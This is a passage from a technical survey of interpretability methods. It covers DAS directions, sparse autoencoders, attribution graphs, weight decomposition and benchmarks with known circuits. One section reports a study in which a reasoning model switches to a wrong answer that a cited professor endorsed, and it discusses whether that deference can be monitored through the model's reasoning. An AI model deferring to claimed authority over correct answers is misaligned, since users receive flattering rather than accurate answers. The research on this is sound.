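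| What the experimenter patches | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP depends mostly on its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP doesn't reproduce its effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. (No direction in the stream is disconnected from every later unit, so there the researchers removed the part that the name mover heads ignore when they decide where to attend.)

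The researchers tested these directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so the MLP result isn't just overfitting. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

The same mechanism helps explain why facts can be edited in layers that don't seem to store them. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues intervened on a single direction and closely approximated the edits made by ROME, the method for changing one fact in an MLP. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, the intervention lost almost all of its effect.

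### What remains in dispute

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that even the third unit of the toy network, the obviously correct location, fails the test in which the disconnected part is removed. Changes along (0, −1, 2) don't affect the output, so part of the direction (0, 0, 1) is disconnected too. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

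But that figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues' procedure rescales it to length 1, and the patch then has its full effect. The patch along (1, 1, 0) also has its full effect after the same treatment. Because the toy network has only one output, removing the disconnected part turns any direction that affects the output into (0, 2, 1), so this network can't show whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, whose MLPs have 768 outputs.

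Their deeper objection is that the toy network has more than one valid description. Its hidden values can be split into components along the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which contribute x, −x and x to the output. Keeping only the first component gives the output x, and removing it gives 0. The same is true of the third, so both directions pass both halves of the test for a localized behavior, and linear algebra provides no reason to prefer one of them.

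Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this about the toy network. They reply that heads and MLPs do different jobs in a real transformer, so a description that keeps them separate is better than one that mixes them. They also expect to find such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained meaningful signals that happened to cancel. The result with random weights is their best evidence, since training can't have built a mechanism that depends on weights it didn't produce.

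The groups also disagree about how to measure success. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. But it also reduced the right name's lead by 46.7 percent, or about 1.6 logits, which is a large effect for a part that normally contributes almost nothing. Wu and colleagues have a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it didn't have to work for any others.

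Neither group thinks GPT-2 small handles name position in the MLP, but they disagree about whether a direction that works only by combining unused and dormant parts should count as a discovery about the network.

### Maps that fit any network

DAS normally uses a rotation, which can find a variable only if it lies in a linear subspace. Some variables may have a more complicated form, which a more flexible map could find. But Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it.

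The main assumptions are that different prompts always produce different activations, so the activations identify the whole prompt, and that every layer has, for each answer, some activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then compute the variable itself and put it in the first coordinate. When the researcher swaps that coordinate, the inverse map can return an activation that leads to the required answer, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

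In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues used a flexible map to match an algorithm for the indirect object task to untrained Pythia models with 100 percent accuracy, although those models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the models were trained. The flexible map failed when the test prompts used names that weren't in its training data, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names.

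The choice of map can also determine where a variable appears to be. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a circuit that compares A₁ with A₂, compares A₃ with A₄, and then checks whether the two results agree. One version stores both results. Another stores the first result and whether they agree, which together determine the second result. A one-to-one relabeling turns one version into the other, so the second result occupies a single variable in one version and is spread over two in the other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where a network represents each variable. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging such descriptions by how well they generalize and predict.

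Restricting the map to linear functions isn't enough either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that affects the output. For example, suppose a model represents the subject's gender as −2 (male) or 2 (female) along one direction and its number as −1 (singular) or 1 (plural) along another, and only number affects the verb. "Man" is then (−2, −1) and "woman" is (2, −1). Patching from "woman" into "man" along (1, 1) gives (0, 1), so the verb becomes plural. Gender therefore appears to control the verb's number, although it never does on a normal run.

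The steering direction here is active in normal use, unlike the dormant unit in the toy network. Sutter and colleagues found such features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They acknowledge that it's hard to define when two directions in a network are independent, so borderline cases will remain.

### Controls for a learned direction

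These failures call for different controls, and no single one is enough.

| Control | What it can detect | What may still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Test on new names, facts and templates | A map that memorized its training examples | The MLP direction in GPT-2 small |
| Repeat the search with untrained or random weights | A map or search that succeeds on almost any network | Unrelated directions that exist only after training |
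| Limit the map, and report accuracy for simpler and more complex maps | A map that computes the variable itself | Linear combinations of unrelated directions |
| Patch the direction's parts separately, and the whole component | A disconnected part joined to a dormant one | Pairs of active directions, unless the researcher knows how to separate them |

Changing the variable in the prompt itself is another useful check. In the gender example, replacing "man" with "woman" doesn't change the verb, which already contradicts the proposed algorithm. The check is less useful when the two variables always change together in the test prompts.

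Researchers can also compare the learned direction with the directions that later units respond to. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream most affects where the name mover heads attend. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence that the model uses something close to the learned direction.

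Even then, the result localizes the variable only at one point in the computation, and doesn't show how many heads wrote it there.

### Changing a few neurons

Patching a direction changes the activations of all its neurons in fixed proportions. This can be a poor way to control the network if the most helpful size of change differs between neurons. For example, if one neuron helps most at twice its usual change in activation and another at half its usual change, and both do harm beyond those points, then no single patching strength is best for both.

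Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, found similar effects when they made Llama 3.2 3B translate from English to French without examples. Their "neurons" are individual values in attention heads' outputs at the last token, not MLP neurons. They used gradients to select the 16 neurons predicted to help most, and tested a random sample of them. Some lowered the right answer's logit instead. The logit also did not change in proportion to the strength of the intervention, and the best strength for one neuron could depend on another neuron in a different layer. By contrast, responses to the neurons that carry a true-or-false verdict were nearly proportional on average.

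Their method therefore chooses the neurons and their individual strengths together, and keeps revising both. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) had earlier searched for small groups of neurons that change a model's grammatical choices. Ernst and colleagues tested 12 tasks in three models. Changing 64 neurons, less than 0.1 percent of those available, gave average accuracies of 86 to 98 percent, depending on the model and type of task. Without the revisions, and with one strength for all 64 neurons, accuracy was 53 to 74 percent. At its best layer, a standard method that adds one vector to the residual stream reached 33 to 63 percent in the two models where they could apply it.

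The comparison with the standard method doesn't rule out that a single direction could do as well, because Ernst and colleagues optimized their interventions for each task, while the standard method averages the outputs of a fixed set of heads. In a separate test of steering open-ended text, their method performed about as well as recent methods that do optimize a direction. The measurements on individual neurons are better evidence that the effects are nonlinear.

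Whether these tasks look distributed depends on how many neurons the experimenter can change. With fewer than 64, changing neurons in several layers worked much better than changing them in one layer a third of the way through the model, but with 64 or more, the single layer was enough. A behavior that seems to require changes in several layers may therefore only require changing a few more neurons in one of them.

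These experiments show that a few neurons can switch a task on, but not that the model relies on them when it learns the task from examples in the prompt. Removing those neurons while the model learns from examples would test that. Some of them may also contribute to many different tasks. When Ernst and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B toward 150 different concepts by changing 256 neurons for each, 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80 percent of the interventions. The model is unlikely to represent any one concept in a neuron that helps produce most of them.

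## Sparse dictionaries and the choice of unit

The methods in the previous section require a researcher to name a variable before finding its direction. Sparse dictionaries instead learn thousands of directions from a model's activations without labels, and researchers use those directions as units. Circuits built from these units are often much smaller than circuits of neurons, but their size also depends on how researchers trained the dictionary.

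### Superposition

The case for sparse dictionaries rests on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, two features a and b can share a single number, h = a − b, if neither is ever negative and both are usually zero. Then max(0, h) recovers a and max(0, −h) recovers b, as long as they aren't active together. If both equal 1, h is 0 and both seem absent. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a nonlinear readout like this one recovers nearly all of both features' variance as the features become rarer, while any linear readout misses at least half.

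With thousands of features, each feature involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. Superposition could therefore explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. But such neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, they also occur when features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons.

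### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c.

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of D is a latent's direction, so x̂ rebuilds x as a sum of directions plus a constant. The dictionary usually has many more latents than x has dimensions. Training chooses W, b, D and c to minimize

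|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity so that only a few latents are active on any input, and λ sets the balance between them. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Neither term measures whether the model uses a latent. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) observe in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that only the reconstruction term relates directly to the model, while sparsity is a proxy for interpretability.

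### From many neurons to a few latents

If a dictionary learns the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) across four neurons, a behavior that depends equally on those neurons depends on one latent. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M with a similar result. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's behavior, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

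Changing the dictionary changes how we describe the model without changing the model itself. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) points out that a dictionary could give every training example its own latent. Every behavior would then involve only one latent on each prompt, and we could learn nothing about the model from the count. A small set of latents is better evidence of localization if the same latents recur across prompts and changing them has the predicted effect.

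Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with this kind of causal support, in which researchers trained a classifier to infer people's professions from Pythia-70M's activations, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, the classifier was 24.4 percent accurate on the group where it did worst. A person then read descriptions of the 67 latents that mattered to the classifier and zeroed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession, which raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0 percent. Zeroing 55 random latents had no effect, but this is a weak control if most of them were inactive on these texts.

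Removing latents chosen with balanced data gave an accuracy of 62.9 percent, while removing neurons chosen the same way gave 41.5 percent. In Gemma 2 2B the gap was wider, at 56.7 percent against 5.6 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers set the latents to zero but replaced the neurons with averages. Still, the results suggest that the latents separated gender from profession better than the neurons did.

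### One variable, many latents

A dictionary can also make a simple variable look distributed. One such variable in the indirect object task is whether the repeated name comes first or second. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) first built a supervised dictionary for this variable. Its vector for each value is a component's average activation over the matching prompts minus the overall average. Replacing the vector for "first" with the vector for "second" had the same effect on the model's answer as the true swap in more than 80 percent of cases.

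Sparse autoencoders trained on the same task split this variable into at least ten latents in the queries of one name mover head. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no clear common meaning, and the sets barely overlapped. Such splitting, where several narrow latents replace one general latent, usually gets worse as dictionaries grow.

Suppose a variable is split among ten latents, each of which fires on a different tenth of the prompts, and removing the active latent lowers the behavior score from 1 to 0. Averaged over all prompts, removing any one latent lowers the score by 0.1, so the participation ratio is 10. The ratio would also be 10 if each latent contributed a tenth of the behavior on every prompt. The two cases differ only on individual prompts, where the ratio is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

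Dictionaries trained with other seeds or other data divided the variable in ways that were more similar than chance, so the split wasn't just an accident of training. The loss function can also favor splitting. In the paper's toy model, activations came from two round clusters, for which two latents should be enough. A dictionary with many random latents still achieved a lower loss than one with two, even with unlimited data. Presumably, with enough latents, one lies closer to a given point than the center of that point's cluster does.

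The number of latents an edit requires also depends on the dictionary's training data. Changing two to six latents was enough to edit the name-position variable when the dictionaries were trained on the task. With dictionaries trained on web text, edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a detectable effect.

Some latents may describe activity that doesn't affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues report a case in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output beyond the first token. A dictionary trained to reconstruct activations used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

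In a related problem, absorption, a general latent fails to fire on inputs where a more specific one fires. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The network's activation on "short" is p + q. Two latents pointing along p and q would each need a value of 1, for a total of 2. If the second latent instead points along p + q, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a value of √2, about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the activity penalty is smaller, so training can favor a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short". *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both the activity penalty and the limit on active latents reward splitting and absorption when reconstruction is equally good.

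*A is for Absorption* (2024) found this in Gemma 2 2B. As Shi and colleagues recount, a latent for words beginning with S did not fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" did. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered the correct letter's logit, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, and no other latent had an effect above 0.5. A researcher who removed only the S latent would find that the model could still spell "short", and might mistake the "short" latent for a backup.

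Results also depend on sparsity. *A is for Absorption* found that when few latents were active per token, first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. When more latents were active, the first-letter latents fired on more of the right words but also on wrong ones. None did as well as a linear probe, which can find the same variable with one direction.

A concept can also need several latents because of its shape. Unless its output is constant, a ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If a model represents age along one direction, a single latent can pick out people over 40 but not people between 40 and 65. Two latents can if one fires above 40 and the other below 65. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives general conditions for when one latent is enough, when several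 are needed together, and when no finite set is enough.

Some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle in a two-dimensional plane. Dictionaries tend to represent such curves with many latents, each covering a small stretch, instead of two that span the plane. Researchers can learn more about localization here by intervening on the whole plane than by counting its latents.

### One latent, several variables

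The activity penalty can also lead a dictionary to combine variables in one latent. In Martin-Linares and Ling's example, if red things are often triangles, one "red triangle" latent incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for "red" and "triangle". A behavior that needs both properties might then appear to depend on one latent, although the model represents color and shape separately and combines them later.

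One study in the survey by Shi and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second dictionary used about four items to reconstruct each direction and captured 55 percent of the directions' variance, which suggests that many latents are composites. But the study examined only the directions and did not test the effect of changing activations, so the smaller pieces may not be the model's own variables either. A dictionary that is too small can also merge features that often occur together, because merging them lowers its reconstruction error.

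Dictionaries can hide part of a behavior in what they fail to reconstruct. Any activation is the sum of the reconstruction and an error term:

x = x̂ + e.

An experimenter who ablates latents but leaves the error term e in place keeps a unit that nobody has interpreted. In the subject–verb experiment, removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted Pythia-70M, so the figure of 100 latents leaves out something the model needs. The researchers also interpreted only smaller circuits, which recovered about 21 percent of the behavior.

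A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small effect. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers split vectors for concepts into two components, one of which contained 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping this small component between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the larger component did so in 5 percent. This result shows why researchers need to measure the effect of e directly, although the small component was not a dictionary's error term.

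### Counting a feature across layers

Features persist in the residual stream, so if layer 3 of a 12-layer model writes a feature, separate dictionaries for layers 3 through 12 may each learn a latent for it. A researcher could then count ten latents for one feature.

A crosscoder uses one dictionary for several layers instead of a separate dictionary for each. Each latent has a direction in every layer the crosscoder covers, so a single latent can represent a feature that persists across layers. Shi and colleagues report that, on an 18-layer model, a crosscoder achieved a lower loss than separate dictionaries with the same total number of latents, although at large scale it took about twice as much computation to train.

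A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of the directions of a few latents, so it approximates a computation instead of reconstructing a vector. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In one example from the survey, one such latent replaced a chain of seven steps.

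Counting a feature once is clearly right if the later latents only describe a feature that is already in the residual stream. It's less clear if later MLPs also strengthen the feature. Suppose the MLPs in layers 3 to 9 each do this. A cross-layer latent could represent all seven contributions, and the feature would look localized in layer 3. Yet removing layer 3's MLP might barely weaken the feature, and a researcher would have to disable all seven MLPs to remove it.

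In the crosscoder results, many latents have large directions in most layers, and some of these directions change gradually from layer to layer. The researchers say these features could form jointly over several layers, or form early and become stronger later. Ablating the real MLPs one at a time and together would help decide between these explanations.

### What attribution graphs can show

An attribution graph maps how latents influence each other and the output on one prompt. To make one, researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders, freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values, and add error terms to correct the transcoders' mistakes. The error terms guarantee that the resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the latents explain the behavior.

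In the 18-layer model, 61 percent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, followed paths made only of cross-layer latents, and the rest passed through error terms. With separate transcoders of the same total size, 37 percent avoided the error terms. The improvement may come partly from shorter paths, which have fewer steps where an error term could enter. Paths averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer latents and 3.7 with separate transcoders. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers judged that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

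These graphs are useful for finding candidate routes, which a researcher can then test by changing latents in the original model. They are much less useful for counting the parts that a behavior uses, because the number of latents in a graph depends on the dictionary and on how many weak connections the researcher removes. Each connection is also a single number measured around one prompt, so the graph doesn't show whether a later unit needs both of its inputs or only one. Braun and colleagues similarly note that an attribution graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output, because it records how strongly units influence each other but not what function connects them.

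Backups are especially easy to miss. If a backup does nothing on a normal run, its latents are inactive and don't appear in the graph. Freezing attention also removes any self-repair that depends on a head attending to a different token.

### When two latents are the same

To compare counts from different dictionaries, researchers have to decide when two latents are the same. In November 2026, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues compared three criteria in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*: whether the latents have similar directions, whether they fire on the same inputs, and whether removing them changes the output in the same way. They prove that the first two can disagree completely. For instance, two latents can share a direction and never fire together, as can happen when a feature splits. The first criterion treats these latents as the same, while the second and third treat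 them as unrelated. The third does so even if the latents do the same job on different prompts, because it compares their effects one input at a time.

Their own method allows partial matches. It gives each latent a weight based on its average squared activation, then distributes that weight among the latents of another dictionary, favoring those that fire on the same inputs. In a small model trained on children's stories, two dictionaries trained with different seeds each had a latent whose top words included "mom", "dad" and "my". The match accounted for 98.75 percent of one latent's weight but only 54.76 percent of the other's, so calling them the same latent would be only partly right.

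Most of the weight in a dictionary belongs to latents that match comparatively well between seeds. Across three larger models and two dictionary sizes, the strongest latents, which hold half of the total weight, accounted for 16 to 29 percent of the mismatch. The weakest, which hold a tenth of the weight, accounted for 28 to 40 percent. A circuit that depends on many weak latents is therefore less likely to reappear with a new seed.

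*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) summarizes evidence that dictionaries trained with different seeds share only some of their latents when researchers match them one to one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the unstable latents still lie in subspaces that recur from run to run. This makes sense because many pairs of directions span the same plane, so two runs may learn different pairs. The paper reproduced this in a toy model, where training recovered the right subspace but not the individual features.

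A researcher can have good evidence that a behavior depends on a particular subspace and poor evidence for the number of latents in it. Claims that latents are stable also depend on what the researcher carries from one training run to the next. Martin-Linares and Ling repeatedly trained a 65,000-latent dictionary on Gemma 2 2B and found 197 latents that they selected in both of the last two rounds. They started each round with the input weights of the previously selected latents frozen, so this overlap is weaker evidence of stability than finding the same 197 latents in independent runs.

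### Pieces of the weights as units

Braun and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, divide up the model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder.

The piece uᵢvᵢᵀ responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and writes one output direction, uᵢ. The pieces and the remainder add up to the original weights, so the method stays within the model's own architecture. A transcoder instead replaces an MLP with a different and usually much wider network.

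For each piece at each token position, a separate network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the piece by some number between g and 1 and penalizes any change in the model's output. A piece with g = 0 must therefore be removable, partly or completely, in any combination with other unimportant pieces, without changing the output. Training picks some of these combinations at random and uses an adversarial search to find others that change the output as much as possible.

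This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both leaves the network's behavior unchanged, but removing only one changes it. The stricter test would therefore count both as important, as with the canceling nodes in the XOR example, which a search for a small sufficient circuit can leave out.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 were ever important, and an average of 205 were important at each token position. They then looked for the pieces needed to predict "her" after "The princess lost". In the table, the worst case is the lowest probability of "her" that an adversarial search found by varying the other pieces.

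| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Probability in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| All (the original model) | 0.586 | not applicable |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

By the usual test of sufficiency, the behavior is localized in six units, which predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. This extra confidence is a warning sign, because it means the small circuit leaves out units that make other words more likely. Switching some of those units back on can destroy the prediction, so the assumption that adding units never harms a working circuit fails for this circuit.

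The 6 pieces can produce the word on their own. The set of 150 also includes pieces that protect the prediction from disturbances, some of which may never occur on a normal run, so neither number is simply a count of the pieces the model uses. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can exploit random interference from pieces the model isn't using, and that they don't know how much robustness to require. Even the 150 pieces were not fully robust.

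The whole decomposition has the same weakness. An adversarial search found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that matter a great deal. The KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the resulting output and the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Even without an adversary, keeping only the pieces marked important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training.

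The method is more stable than transcoders when the dictionary size changes. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew with the dictionary. They attribute this stability to the any-combination test, because many narrow copies of one mechanism would interfere with each other when several were switched on together. So far they have shown this only for small models.

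Most of the pieces that determine attention in this model have weights in several attention heads. A single piece could therefore look like a behavior distributed over heads, although the weights alone don't show that every one of those heads contributes to the result.

### Testing a claim about latents

Before claiming that a behavior uses a certain number of latents, researchers should check that the number holds across dictionaries. They can repeat the analysis with several dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and seeds, and report how the count varies. If the count rises from ten to forty in a larger dictionary, but removing the subspace the latents span always has the same effect, only the subspace is a stable finding.

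They should also remove related latents together, including specific latents that may have absorbed a general one. Braun and colleagues' bracket experiment shows how to read such a test, using pieces of MLPs as the units. The model gave a closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Removing one MLP piece lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. In log-odds, the separate losses of 1.86 and 1.32 add up to 3.19, close to the joint loss of 3.22. The two pieces therefore contributed almost additively, with no sign that either was a backup for the other.

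Researchers should also ablate the error term e separately. They can keep the chosen latents unchanged, replace e with its value from another prompt, and report how much of the behavior disappears. If most of it disappears, the latents are not enough to produce the behavior, even if they reconstruct the activations well.

Finally, the latents should do better than neurons and random directions. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries whose directions were frozen at random values or kept close to them. A language model could predict from written descriptions when these dictionaries' latents would fire almost as well as it could for ordinary dictionaries (0.87 versus 0.90). On one test of editing facts, these dictionaries scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own directions.

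On the more demanding indirect object task, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* found that dictionaries with frozen random directions were much worse at editing names and positions than ordinary dictionaries trained on the same task. But the frozen dictionaries did about as well as dictionaries trained on web text, which are closer to the kind researchers usually use.

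Another control trains a dictionary on a network with random weights. Shi and colleagues found that the best dictionaries for a transformer trained on chess games reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a randomly initialized transformer. The dictionaries had therefore captured something that the model learned. But linear probes scored 0.98, so the dictionaries still missed some information about the board.

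## Failed searches and tests with known answers

Researchers sometimes look for the location of a behavior, find none, and conclude that the behavior is distributed. The strength of this conclusion depends on how likely the search was to find a location if one existed. Researchers can estimate this likelihood by running the same search on networks whose mechanisms they already know.

### What a null result can support

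Let p be the probability that a search finds a localized mechanism when the network has one (the search's power). Let f be the probability that it reports a location when the network has none. A failed search multiplies the odds that a localized mechanism exists by

(1 − p) / (1 − f).

Suppose the probability of a localized mechanism is 50 percent before the search and f is 5 percent. If the search has a power of 90 percent, a failure lowers that probability to about 10 percent. If the power is 20 percent, a failure lowers it only to about 46 percent, so the failure is very weak evidence against a localized mechanism.

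A search's chance of finding a mechanism depends on how the network implements it. Removing one head at a time might always reveal a behavior that depends on a single head, but never one that either of two heads can produce alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards for claims about how models explain themselves, therefore treats a negative result only as "not established". Such a result covers one intervention at one site and one strength, with one way of measuring the outcome.

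Shortcuts can further reduce a search's power. Many searches use attribution patching, which estimates each patch's effect from gradients instead of running the patch. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists known errors in these estimates. For example, effects can cancel, so a unit that matters can get a score near zero.

### The authority-hint study

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for the mechanism behind a model's deference to experts. They gave 398 multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. One version of each question began by saying a Stanford professor believed one of the wrong options. The model chose that option on 112 questions. It might have chosen some of these options anyway, so the researchers also defined a strict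 subset, the 48 of these questions that the model answered correctly without the endorsement. For example, on a question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, the model switched from pilgrimages to trade routes when the prompt said the professor believed the answer was trade routes, but not when it presented trade routes as the user's own belief.

They then ran seven patching tests, which copied activations from the run without the endorsement (clean) into the run with it (hinted). Let m be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the endorsed one. The share of the clean margin that a patch restores is

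R = (m(patched) − m(hinted)) / (m(clean) − m(hinted)),

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. Each test compared the average R in changed cases with the average in controls, where the endorsement had not changed the answer.

Only one test gave a positive difference. The researchers scanned 144 sites (six layers at each of the last 24 tokens) in 33 changed cases and 33 controls, and picked the sites where patching restored more in the changed cases than in the controls. The difference was negative when they patched the selected sites together, and also when they tested sites on cases not used to choose them. The scan probably picked up noise. If none of the 144 sites had any real effect, about seven would still pass a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate.

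Li and colleagues give two readings. Susceptibility to authority may be distributed and depend on context, or their methods may be too limited to find the mechanism. They describe the behavior as "monitorable but not compactly localized under the tested methods". ("Monitorable" means that another model could tell which answers had changed. It was right in all 22 cases it judged, but a rule that looked only at the final answer would have been right too.)

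The narrow wording is appropriate, because the tests give little reason to prefer the first reading. The scan skipped most layers and every token before the last 24, including the endorsement. It also patched only one site at a time. If two sites each passed on enough of the professor's influence to change the answer, patching either one would restore almost nothing, and the scan would miss a mechanism with just two parts.

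Another problem is that R divides the patch's effect by the endorsement's effect, so it can be high even when both are small. Suppose the endorsement lowers the margin from 4 to −4 in a changed case, and a patch raises it by 2. Then R is 2/8, or 0.25. In a control, the endorsement might lower the margin only from 5.0 to 4.9, so a patch that raises it by 0.1 gets an R of 1. Subtracting the control's R from the changed case's R gives −0.75, although the patch raised the margin 20 times as much in the changed case. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a negative difference is therefore not direct evidence of a weaker mechanism in the changed cases.

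A more informative experiment would train a copy of the model to defer to experts through a few chosen units, then check whether the same seven tests find those units.

### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can get a network with a known mechanism by writing the mechanism themselves. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that compiles human-readable programs, such as one that reverses a list, into the weights of a transformer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that, unlike trained networks, the compiled ones have mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) adds that each network performs only one task, so researchers can't compare prompts that use its circuit with prompts that don't. A method that finds a circuit in such a network may still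 miss one in a language model.

InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow a chosen circuit. For 85 of them the circuit comes from a compiled program, and for the other it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Training swaps activations between two inputs in both the network and the program:

1. If the swapped unit belongs to the circuit, the network's output must change exactly as the program's does.
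2. If it lies outside the circuit, the output must stay the same.

The weights of these networks look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. But training penalizes backups outside the circuit, because if an outside unit could take over from one inside, swapping the inside unit would not change the output in the way the program requires. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method finds a compact circuit with no backup outside it.

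Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared search methods on a network of this kind, with a known IOI circuit. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks an edge in the circuit above an edge outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and the best method scored 0.81. Patching each edge separately and measuring its exact effect scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of the random rankings they tried. They suggest that they may have used too few examples, since this method is slow, or that the separate effects of edges may not predict their joint effect.

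The same exact method did better than any other on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, so a method that succeeds on one network may fail on another. Makou and colleagues note that even in GPT-2 small, different combinations of search method and metric find different parts of the published IOI circuit, and none finds every head.

Nobody knows the true circuits in the benchmark's four ordinary language models, so Mueller and colleagues build circuits of many sizes and measure the average gap between their performance and the full model's. A poor method and a distributed behavior can produce the same score. In the equal-shares network, any circuit with a fraction k of the units recovers a fraction k of the behavior, so the average gap is 1/2 for every method.

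Another approach is to train a network to keep a function in a chosen place. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by blocking some gradients during training, so that chosen data change only a chosen region of the network. The model may still learn something similar elsewhere from other data. Boglioni and colleagues trained models to keep personal details in randomly chosen weights. These models come closer to a test of distribution because the weights are scattered, but the researchers know only where the details could be stored, not how many of the weights are needed to recall them.

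Known redundancy is rarer. The AND and OR gates that Chen, Yang and colleagues built have it by design, on a very small scale. In tiny networks, researchers can also test every possible circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier work that did this and found several circuits for the same behavior. It extends the idea to pretrained models by testing every subset of a selected group of neurons. Redundancy can also appear without anyone planting it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studied a model designed for interpretability research and found that, for some prompts, a small set of neurons reproduced the prediction, yet removing those neurons left much of the prediction intact.

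A benchmark of only compact circuits can't test a claim that a behavior is distributed, because a method that always returned a small circuit could get a perfect score. This is a real concern because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A better benchmark would implement the same behavior in one component, in two copies, and across a hundred components that contribute equally, then count how often each method identifies the right arrangement.

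### When the worse circuit gets the better score

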